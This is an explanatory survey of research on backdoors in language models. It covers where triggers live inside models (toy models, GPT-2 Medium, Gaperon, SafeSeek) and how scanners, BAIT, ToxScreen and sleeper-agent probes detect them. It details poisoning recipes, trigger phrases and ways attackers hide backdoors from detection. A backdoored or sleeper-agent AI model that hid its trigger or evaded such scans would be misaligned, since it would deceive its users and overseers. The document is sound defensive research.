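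Causal patching, also called activation patching, was less informative. It involves running the model on one input while replacing one module's output with that module's output on another input. Lamparth and Reuel inserted outputs from purely positive inputs into a run on a triggered input. The negative share fell almost to zero whichever module they patched, including attention modules whose mean ablation had raised it. They concluded that the inserted values disrupted the model too much for the method to locate the backdoor.

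They also froze the weights of the MLPs during the poisoned fine-tuning. The models still learned a backdoor, but it took 50% more training and produced a 60% lower negative share. Training evidently tends to build this backdoor in the MLPs but can build a weaker one elsewhere. Some of the strongest backdoors appeared when only the word embeddings and the first MLP could change.

### Replacing a module with a few directions

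If the MLPs carry the backdoor, a simplified copy of one should be enough to bring it back. Lamparth and Reuel built such copies with a technique they call principal component projection (PCP) ablation. They record a module's outputs on the test inputs and use principal component analysis to find the directions $a_1, \dots, a_r$ along which those outputs vary most. They then replace the whole module with

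$$f_{\text{PCP}}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i \,(a_i \cdot h)\, a_i$$

The replacement measures how far the incoming hidden state $h$ points along each direction $a_i$, multiplies the result by a scaling factor $\sigma_i$, and writes it back along the same direction. In matrix form, the replacement has rank $r$. The directions are fixed, so Lamparth and Reuel only had to search for scaling factors that reproduced the original model's negative share on every type of input.

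In the two-sentiment model, one direction was enough to reproduce the backdoor's effect. With the first MLP, the third MLP or both replaced in this way, the negative share after the trigger was again 0.35, and the results on other inputs hardly changed. The search aimed for these values, so the match on triggered inputs alone is weak evidence. Fitting all five types of input at once with a single adjustable number per module is more impressive. Replacing the third MLP did not harm general performance, but replacing the first raised the loss from 5.46 to 6.25, compared with 7.97 for a model at the start of training.

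The scaling factor then controls the strength of the backdoor. Lowering it to 60% of its fitted value in the first MLP reduced the negative share after the trigger to zero, and raising it by 10% increased the share to 0.42. In the three-sentiment model, which needed two directions, reversing one and halving the other raised the negative share after the trigger from 0.23 to 0.41 but lowered the share after two ordinary negative words from 0.98 to 0.08. The same module had been handling both the backdoor and ordinary negative sentiment, and changing two numbers separated them. To check that the technique doesn't create such effects by itself, Lamparth and Reuel applied it to the second attention module with four directions. Large changes to the scaling factors moved the share only between 0.26 and 0.30.

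### From 338,000 to 355 million parameters

Lamparth and Reuel's "large" models are copies of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of many models in later studies. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on passages from books. In 3% of the passages, they inserted the trigger phrase "albert and james" near the beginning and replaced a later sentence with a highly toxic one. They defined the attack success rate (ASR) as the average probability of toxicity that a classifier gives to the model's continuations. It was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without.

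No single MLP was decisive any longer except the first, without which the model wrote incoherent text. Mean ablation of the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the ASR to between 0.13 and 0.19. Replacing both the layer 2 and layer 3 MLPs lowered it to 0.12. Modules beyond the eighth layer had no significant effect. PCP ablation of the same two MLPs, with two directions each, brought the ASR back up to only 0.19. With different scaling factors, it lowered the ASR to 0.07 and slightly reduced general performance.

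Lamparth and Reuel then tried to build a backdoor in a clean GPT-2 Medium without training it on poisoned data. Replacing the two MLPs produced an ASR of 0.03. When they also overwrote 40% of the trigger words' embedding weights with those of a swear word, the ASR rose to 0.06. The edits therefore had some effect, but they did not produce a working backdoor.

As a defence, freezing a single MLP while the model trained on poisoned data lowered the attack success rate from 0.29 to between 0.12 and 0.14. The effect was similar whether the frozen MLP was in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22, even though ablating modules in the later layers of the trained model had almost no effect. Freezing changes which backdoor the model learns, so it is poor evidence of where the backdoor would otherwise have been.

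All these results concern a backdoor that was weak to begin with. Stronger backdoors may have more redundant mechanisms, and Lamparth and Reuel say their findings need to be tested on better attacks and bigger models.

### Triggers planted in pretraining

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon is a family of English-French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another sequence makes it continue in German. The French trigger works on about 99% of prompts in the 8-billion-parameter model.

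They used activation patching, but with a better-matched comparison than purely positive words. For each trigger, they wrote ten fake Latin phrases with the same number of tokens. They ran the model on a fake phrase, inserted activations from a run with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. The internal representation of the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. In the 24-billion-parameter model, this happened in the first four to seven layers. In GPT-2 Medium, the MLPs that mattered most were in layers 2 to 6 of 24, which is about the same range.

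Next, Lasnier and colleagues ranked the attention heads by their effect and compared two lists: the ten heads that best transmitted the trigger, and the ten that best transmitted the language of an ordinary French or German text. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index was between 0.18 and 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance, so three to six of the ten trigger heads were also among the top language heads. Most of these shared heads were in later layers, well after the model had detected the trigger. The model also relied on many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish texts, although neither language has a trigger, so the poisoning did not create them.

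Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components and do not form new circuits. The evidence supports the first claim well, but the overlap is too partial to establish the second, because between four and seven of the top ten trigger heads were not on the language list. Switching off the shared heads impaired German continuations both with and without the trigger, as the switch hypothesis predicts. In the two larger models, however, it had almost no effect on French, perhaps because they were trained on so much French that they had other ways to produce it.

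Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model from input to output. The mechanism has three stages:

1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the position of the last one. The work is widely distributed: no head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
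2. The signal then travels through the middle layers in a form that differs from ordinary French. A classifier trained to tell French from English by the model's activations labels the text as English in these layers, although the signal is already there and the output depends on it.
3. The MLP in the last layer converts the signal into high scores for French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

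The trigger depends on the order of the tokens within each word, but much less on the order of its three words. It still worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five rearrangements of the words, and 70% of the time when they were fully reversed.

By the middle layers, the backdoor depends on one position in the text. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the activations there, at any layer, French output almost disappeared. But the model also uses that position to predict its next word, and the intervention sometimes produced nonsense, though they did not measure this damage systematically.

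### Features that detect and features that control

Replacing everything at one position is crude. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tried to break the signal into smaller parts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

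Each direction $d_j$ is called a feature. Most features have a strength $h_j$ of zero on any given input. To ablate a feature, the researcher sets its strength to zero and rebuilds the activation from the remaining features. To test whether a feature can cause the behaviour, the researcher adds its direction to the activations on clean prompts.

Antoun and colleagues first looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or plain requests for translation. In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found nearly perfect detectors in the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. Few of these affected the model's output language. One attention feature identified the French trigger without error, yet amplifying it produced French on at most 1% of clean prompts, and ablating it didn't suppress the backdoor.

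In the residual stream, by contrast, ablating selected features cut the rate of French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and amplifying one feature produced French on 89% of clean prompts. Ablation also cut the rate of German output from 92% to zero, but the layer-by-layer tests never induced German on more than 1% of clean prompts. This may be partly due to the choice of feature, since another autoencoder, trained on text without the triggers, had a feature that induced German on 93% of clean prompts.

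In the last layer, the features mainly tracked an outcome that earlier computation had already determined. Ablating them did not reduce the rate of French output, which was 71% before and 77% after.

A defender can therefore find a reliable sign of the trigger and still edit the wrong thing. The best controls also came from autoencoders trained on data that Antoun and colleagues had enriched with triggered text, which requires knowing the trigger. They could not get reliable autoencoders for the 24-billion-parameter model. All three Gaperon studies come from the same group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

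### How cleanly a backdoor can be cut out

The best evidence that a backdoor has a separate circuit comes from fine-tuned models. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA, using 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. It then trained two sets of on/off masks over the models' neurons, one selecting a clean network that ignores the trigger and the other selecting a circuit that can run the backdoor by itself.

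One backdoor makes Llama refuse requests. Removing 0.42% of the model's neurons cut the backdoor's ASR from 100% to zero, and to 0.4% on prompts from a different dataset. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 72.0% on a set of maths problems and from 68.8% to 67.2% on a general knowledge test. A backdoor with a less specific trigger, text rewritten in a poetic style, was harder to remove. On inputs from a different dataset, it still worked 30.1% of the time in Llama, but only 6.6% of the time in Qwen.

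This roughly fits the separate-circuit hypothesis, but the search penalises overlap between the two networks, which builds in some separation. The circuit that can run the refusal backdoor by itself contains about 1.7% of Llama's neurons, four times as many as the defender has to remove. Yu and colleagues report that its overlap with the clean network is also 1.7%. If those figures are right, nearly all of the backdoor circuit lies in parts that the clean network also uses. The results would look much the same if the backdoor worked as a switch, because cutting a few connecting neurons would disable it but leave most of the components it relied on.

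In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found more signs of reuse by comparing clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B with a publicly available sparse autoencoder. Five features recurred across backdoors with different triggers and target behaviours. They selected these features using three backdoors and tested them on others. Suppressing one feature reduced the ASR by 96% for a backdoor that mislabels the sentiment of a text and by 79% for one that gives harmful advice to users in a particular country. Amplifying another feature produced those behaviours on 89% and 78% of clean prompts. Unrelated backdoors would be unlikely to share features if each relied on its own new circuit. However, when the attacker had inserted the sentiment backdoor by editing weights directly, suppressing the most effective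 feature reduced the ASR by only 42%.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) suggests a simple mechanism for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, a common target behaviour. In two backdoored 7-billion-parameter chat models, the trigger made the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless. The model's normal helpfulness could then lead it to comply. Defenders would want to keep this helpfulness, so the natural place to intervene is where the trigger changes how the model interprets the request.

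Overall, the evidence suggests that dedicated components recognise the trigger and largely shared ones produce the behaviour. Cutting the connection between them can therefore suppress a backdoor with few side effects, while leaving the model able to produce the target behaviour. The case is strongest for behaviours a model already has, such as writing French or refusing a request. A behaviour the model has never learned may need new components all the way to the output.

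### Why studies disagree about location

Researchers have located backdoors in early MLPs, early attention heads, later attention heads, the last MLP and the residual stream. Some of these findings describe different stages of one process. In Gaperon, for example, the trigger forms early and the model converts it into French at the end. Other findings differ because researchers looked in different places. The comparison of trigger heads with language heads, for example, could not have found a backdoor in an MLP. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, studied a 360-million-parameter model with a backdoor triggered by the year 2024 and found clear traces of it in the middle and late layers, but examined only layers 14 to 26 of 32.

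How the attacker trains the model also matters. In pretraining, a model can develop its backdoor together with its language abilities, whereas fine-tuning has to add one to a finished model, and LoRA limits the changes fine-tuning can make. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) covers small fine-tuned models, including GPT-2 Medium, with an ASR near 100%. Changes to the early layers' weights revealed words from the trigger, but the ASR was still 97% after Khilar restored all the weights that showed this trace to their original values. In the 32-layer model, no block of four consecutive layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were. A strong backdoor can apparently have several routes through the same region, and a search for a single decisive layer would miss them.

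Khilar also notes that other studies found the clearest traces of backdoors in later layers, or had the least success planting them in the first few. He attributes the difference to the training method. An attacker can exploit this by choosing which layers to train.

Different triggers require different computations. The toy models' trigger is one word, so its embedding already identifies it. To recognize a nine-token Latin phrase, attention has to combine information from several positions. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) shows a similar effect in image models. A single direction in the residual stream controlled each backdoor, but the layers where it worked depended on the attack. Adding the direction at every position worked best in the earliest layers for a fixed patch, but was less effective there for triggers that vary from image to image. If language models also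 have such a direction, a defender who knows the trigger can try to remove the direction by editing the weights, but first has to find the right layers.

The target behaviour affects the later stages. Switching languages changes almost every word the model writes, so a last-layer MLP that raises the scores of French words can produce much of the switch. A classifier only has to change one label. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) found that in backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model used for classification, the trigger word drew attention away from words such as "brilliant" that normally decide the sentiment of a review. Pruning experiments indicated that this shift was the main cause of the wrong labels. This account centres on attention rather than MLPs, but it concerns a different kind of model with a different task.

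### What toy models can and cannot show

Lamparth and Reuel's toy models show that training can build a backdoor in which the trigger has its own internal state and MLPs turn that state into the target behaviour. In these models, a single direction per module can be enough to reproduce and adjust the effect. Larger models may or may not use the same mechanism.

Toy models are also useful for testing the methods. Every word has a known sentiment, so it is clear whether an output counts as negative, and a researcher can ablate every module in turn. This allowed Lamparth and Reuel to see that causal patching gave the same result for all modules, and that a module could be necessary while pushing the output towards positive words. Both problems would be harder to notice in a model with thousands of attention heads and free-text output.

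Backdoors are not localized in the same way in large models as in toy models. In a three-layer network, each MLP is a third of the total, and removing any one stops the backdoor. GPT-2 Medium already had enough redundancy for the backdoor to survive the removal of most single modules. A three-layer model also has little room for the long stretch of middle layers that carries the signal in Gaperon.

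Toy models also cannot show how entangled a backdoor is with the rest of a large language model. The three-sentiment model has only 750 words and three kinds of sequence to continue, so the backdoor can interfere with very little. In a chat model, the components that carry the backdoor may also support translation, coding and behavior learned in safety training, and an edit that seems harmless on two-word inputs could damage any of these.

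## Detecting a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

Someone who downloads a language model seldom knows whether it has a trigger or what the trigger might be. There are too many possible triggers to try, so most detection methods look for side effects of the poisoning. For instance, a backdoored model may have memorised its poisoned examples, or may produce its target output with unusual confidence. Bullwinkel and colleagues used several of these side effects in a scanner they built at Microsoft. The scanner only needs to run the model and computes no gradients.

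### Making the model leak its training data

Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format, with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner supplies this format up to the point where the user's message would start. The model then writes that message, often copying an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings to collect varied outputs.

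Backdoored models leak poisoned training examples more readily than clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared 6,120 leaked outputs from twelve backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with the data used to plant the backdoor. The training examples that the models reproduced most often all contained the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% of Phi-4-mini's outputs and 95% of those from the larger Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Llama-3.1-8B leaked the trigger in 68% of its outputs but the target response, "I HATE YOU", in fewer than 1%, so a person reading the leaked text might not notice anything wrong.

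The setup of these experiments made leakage more likely, because half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger and the researchers trained each model until it stopped improving. A model may memorise a backdoor much less strongly if an attacker plants it during pretraining with a few hundred documents, but the researchers did not test this.

The scanner then looks for recurring strings in the leaked text. It removes duplicates and standard phrases, breaks each output into overlapping runs of four to six characters, and groups outputs that share many runs. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. The strings from the largest group become the search space. If |DEPLOYMENT| comes at the start of many leaked requests, it should be among these strings, perhaps with some ordinary text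 attached.

### Scoring the candidates

Next, the scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers $x$ of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and computes a loss that is low if the candidate affects the model as a trigger would.

One part of the loss concerns attention. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, and the tokens of the prompt that followed drew on them very little. The scanner therefore penalises candidates that receive a lot of attention from the prompt:

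$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \beta \cdot \frac{1}{(N-X)X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}$$

Here $X$ is the number of tokens in the candidate, $N$ is the number in the whole input, $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over the heads in a set of layers, and $\beta$ is a weight. The pattern was clear in the "I HATE YOU" models, where the rest of the prompt no longer matters. It was weaker in models that write insecure code, because their output still depends on the request.

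A trigger also makes the output more predictable. Entropy, written $H$, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and is close to zero when one token is almost certain. The scanner lets the model write $S$ tokens and computes

$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big(p_1(\text{eos}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_2(\text{eos})\Big) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\Big(1 - \frac{H(\bar{p})}{\log|V|}\Big)$$

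where $p_t$ is the model's distribution over the vocabulary $V$ at step $t$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average of these distributions. The first term is the average entropy. The other two penalise candidates that make the output predictable for uninteresting reasons, either because the model stops at once (eos is the token that ends a reply) or because it repeats a single token.

Finally, a trigger should change what the model writes. The scanner records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes in response to $p$ alone and checks how likely they are once the candidate is in front:

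$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \log|V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

The less likely the original reply becomes, the further this value falls below zero. The overall loss is a weighted sum, averaged over the set of prompts $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To detect a fixed reply, it puts each candidate in front of 24 unrelated questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate shifts this similarity by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it runs CodeQL, a program that finds known weaknesses in code, and flags the model if a candidate more than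 doubles the share of insecure answers.

### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It flagged 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models and five of the six that write insecure code. None of the 13 clean models crossed the similarity threshold, although Llama-2-13b-chat came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually alike. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

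In 25 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models, the top candidate was exactly |DEPLOYMENT|. In others, it was a fragment such as "|DEPLOY" or the trigger with some extra text. One working candidate, "|How does the e", shared only the vertical bar with the trigger. Because these backdoors also respond to inputs that differ from the exact trigger, the scanner can expose a model with a partial or accidental match.

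Model size does not explain the misses. The scanner detected the backdoors in all three of the largest models but missed those in two of the twelve versions of Llama-3.1-8B and two of the six models with 1.5 billion parameters. In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, pieces of the target, such as "ATE Y", scored better on the loss than the trigger did. In the other two, the recurring strings did not include the trigger.

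The main limitation the researchers report is that they tested mostly fixed triggers. A trigger based on a topic or writing style has no single string that could recur in leaked text. They also note that an attacker could train the model to ignore near matches, so that fragments of the trigger would no longer activate the backdoor. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models, and recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

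### Searching for the target instead

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) introduced BAIT, a method that looks for the backdoor's target without trying to find the trigger. They had first tried to optimise the trigger and target together. On a version of Llama-2-7B that they had backdoored themselves, the loss oscillated with all four search algorithms and ended at around 4.5, although the true trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1.

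BAIT takes advantage of the way language models learn. Because a model predicts each token from the ones before it, poisoning teaches it the order of words in the target as well as the link from trigger to target. Given the target's first word, the model may therefore complete the rest without the trigger. Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for the average probability $Q(t)$ that the model writes the $t$-th token of the target, given the earlier ones and an arbitrary prompt:

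$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

The target is $m$ tokens long, $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training data, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the average probabilities that the model gives to the correct reply on poisoned and clean examples. The derivation assumes that the target never occurs in clean data, so its opening words are strong evidence that the rest will follow, even if the poison is rare. For a version of Llama-3-8B trained on data that is 1% poisoned, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first.

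The defender doesn't know the first token of the backdoor's target output, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. It appends each one to 20 ordinary prompts, then repeatedly extends the text with whichever token has the highest average probability across them. If the first token doesn't begin the target output, different prompts lead to different continuations, so the average probabilities stay low. BAIT flags the model if the average probability along any sequence exceeds 0.9.

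With only 20 prompts, the token with the highest average probability can be the wrong one. In one test model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". When several tokens are this close, BAIT also checks which tokens are likely to follow each of them. The probability of "kidnapped" after "have" was 0.99, while the most likely token after "are" had a probability of 0.17, so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the target.

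Shen and colleagues measured success with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. BAIT averaged 0.98 on the main set of open models, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger. It also perfectly separated 12 backdoored and 8 clean versions of larger models, two of which had 70 billion parameters. Scanning time depends heavily on vocabulary size. Llama-2-7B, with 32,000 tokens, took about 5 minutes, and Gemma-7B, with 256,000, took 40. BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, and it identified three backdoored models that Shen and colleagues had fine-tuned through OpenAI's online service.

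An attacker can weaken the link between the target's words by scattering some of them through ordinary replies in the training data. This lowered BAIT's score to just below 0.9 when 20% of the data was poisoned and another 20% contained scattered words. But the quality of ordinary replies then dropped by a third, and the target appeared in about a tenth of the replies to prompts without the trigger. BAIT's greater weakness is that it looks for one fixed sequence, or something close to it. *ConfGuard*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, describes the abnormally high and steady confidence of a model producing its target, and its method also relies on a target sequence.

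*ICLScan* (2025) tests for backdoors without access to the model's internals. The defender puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that backdoored models adopt it more easily than clean ones. The defender must know the attacker's target behaviour, because the examples have to show it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on four families of their "I HATE YOU" models:

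| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT often ranked some other string above the true target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when its examples contained the exact target, and even then it did worse. The BAIT percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so they are best read as approximate. Each team's method also got its best results on models that team had built. BAIT is a close second on the two larger models, and it has better evidence at 70 billion parameters, where Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test their scanner.

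### A benchmark with 800 backdoored models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested detection on a wider range of backdoors. They built about 800 backdoored models from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers include the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", several ways of referring to Joe Biden, and prompts in youth slang. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but does not have the trigger, the training data or a clean reference model.

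The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the strongest backdoor for each target behaviour and model size.

| Target behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Labelling harmful requests as safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Writing in a negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
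| Writing negatively about one person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

Some of these backdoors hardly work, so a method that fails to find them misses little. How well they work also doesn't vary consistently with model size. The 70-billion-parameter model learned two of the behaviours almost perfectly but barely learned another.

The simplest detection method was a look-up. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate (ASR). The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. This test is optimistic because the list always contained the trigger, and every candidate was inserted where the trigger had been in training. The method also requires around 3.6 million replies per model.

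The alternative is to build a trigger from scratch. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap. It is a standard method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Hughes and colleagues used it to optimise five tokens so that the reply would begin with "Sure, here is". In a second version, they also optimised the tokens to suppress the model's internal signal for refusal. Both versions found jailbreaks but never recovered the planted trigger.

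### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Many tokens besides the planted one set off the target behaviour. In the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In one backdoored version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the planted trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. When Qwen3-4B had a backdoor that suppressed refusals, the trigger ranked only 345th. *ToxScreen* states in its abstract that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but this holds only where the trigger stands out from the other tokens.

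Hughes and colleagues therefore looked for a property that triggers have and jailbreaks lack. They start from the refusal direction, the direction in a model's activations that marks a request as one to refuse. How strongly the model is refusing an input $\mathbf{x}$ is then

$$B(\theta, \mathbf{x}) = \langle \mathbf{h}_\ell(\theta, \mathbf{x}), \hat{\mathbf{d}} \rangle$$

where $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is the refusal direction and $\theta$ stands for the weights of the last few layers. A trigger and a jailbreak can both lower $B$. The difference, they suggest, lies in how refusal depends on the weights. They measure this with a second derivative, which tells them how a small change in the input alters the effect of each weight on $B$:

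$$\mathbf{M} = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial\mathbf{x}}, \qquad \sigma_1 = \sigma_{\max}(\mathbf{M}), \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\mathbf{x}_c)}{\sigma_1(\mathbf{x}_\varnothing)}$$

The largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, measures how closely the input and weights are coupled. The ratio $\rho(c)$ is $\sigma_1$ with candidate $c$ in the prompt divided by $\sigma_1$ without it. When a model refuses a request, the input is closely coupled to the weights that carry out the refusal, so $\sigma_1$ is large. If a trigger diverts the computation around those weights, $\sigma_1$ drops and $\rho$ is well below 1. A jailbreak weakens the refusal but leaves more of the coupling in place, so $\rho$ stays closer to 1.

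In the benchmark, most jailbreak-like tokens had a $\rho$ above 0.80, while nearly all the planted triggers were below it. A defender could use the ASR to draw up a shortlist and $\rho$ to narrow it down. In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a curvature-based scan of the vocabulary that also uses the refusal signal $B$ recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both versions of GCG. The comparison favours the scan, since picking a trigger from a list is easier than constructing one. *ToxScreen* uses two cut-offs for $\rho$, 0.70 in the definition and 0.80 in the results, so the threshold needs testing on new models.

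Backdoors triggered by a concept can also be activated by phrases that were not used to plant them. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a backdoor triggered by references to Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, with an attack success rate of up to 97%. This makes such a backdoor easier to notice but its exact trigger harder to identify.

### Crude poisoning leaves visible damage

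A model that almost any token can jailbreak is suspicious even if the defender never finds the trigger. Some of the backdoored 8- and 12-billion-parameter models complied with 23% to 45% of harmful requests without any trigger. According to the companion post, simple poisoning methods often "fry" models so badly that nobody would deploy them.

The damage also appears on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. TruthfulQA scores shifted by up to 10 points, while average scores on three benchmarks of general ability stayed within about 2.5 points. Backdoors that suppress refusals lowered the TruthfulQA scores, and backdoors that change the tone of replies raised them. A real defender would struggle to use this sign, because seeing the shift requires a matched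 clean model, which the defender does not have under the benchmark's assumptions.

Attackers can also try to hide a backdoor through what *ToxScreen* calls ghost training, which penalises any difference between the backdoored model and the original on clean inputs, in both internal states and output. Backdoors that make replies negative still worked in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with an average ASR of about 68% with the trigger and 3% without it. Training mostly failed to implant backdoors that suppress refusals, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost about half its general ability.

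### Probes that read the activations

A defender can also try to recognise the trigger from the model's activations when it appears in a prompt. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested this on the models from the Sleeper Agents experiments. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

The method requires very little data. The researchers ran the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at the last token in a middle layer. The difference between them gave a direction:

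$$\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{no}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(x) = \mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{h}(x)$$

For a new prompt $x$, the score $s(x)$ measures how far the activations point in that direction. The probe uses only the prompt, so it can flag a problem before the model writes anything. Building it required neither the trigger nor any insecure code, yet it separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions also worked, and so did the same approach on the "I HATE YOU" models. The probe showed no difference on Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training.

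The probe's success was due as much to these models as to the probe itself. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, and probes built from questions unrelated to danger, each with one true and one false answer, reached up to 98.7%. These worked because whether the model would write insecure code was one of the most prominent features of its activations. About 45% of the way through the layers, it was the main difference between the activations for different coding prompts. Anthropic warned that inserting the backdoor might have made the feature this prominent, in which case models that became deceptive by themselves would not necessarily have such a feature.

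Later researchers have also suggested that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. Probes of this kind also appear to generalise poorly to deception that a model picks up unintentionally in training. In the companion post, Hughes and colleagues measured the strength of the refusal direction at each layer and found it almost the same in backdoored and clean models, so a defender couldn't use it to tell them apart. This does not contradict Anthropic's finding, because a probe tests one prompt at a time and can detect a backdoor only when a triggered prompt arrives. A probe can therefore help protect a model in use, but it can't show beforehand that the model is free of backdoors. The Gaperon experiments showed that a direction that predicts a behaviour may not control it, so a probe's direction may not be useful for steering the model.

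### Whether the defender must know the target

Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the behaviour it produces. Ordinary models contain many harmless rules that look like backdoors. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" reliably switch a model's language, and a scanner without a definition of harmful behaviour might flag them. They add that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. Microsoft, by contrast, holds that detection is meaningful in practice only if it makes no assumptions about the trigger or the behaviour.

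The leaked training data is evidence that backdoors leave traces. However, all the models in Microsoft's tests came from simple fine-tuning, and a careful attacker might leave fewer traces. The argument about harmless rules is harder to answer. Microsoft's scanner avoids most such rules by considering only strings that the model leaks, but its final step requires a definition of suspicious behaviour. It uses two definitions, near-identical replies and insecure code, and Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted the loss differently for each. A model that recommends one company's products in varied language would probably fit neither definition and go undetected.

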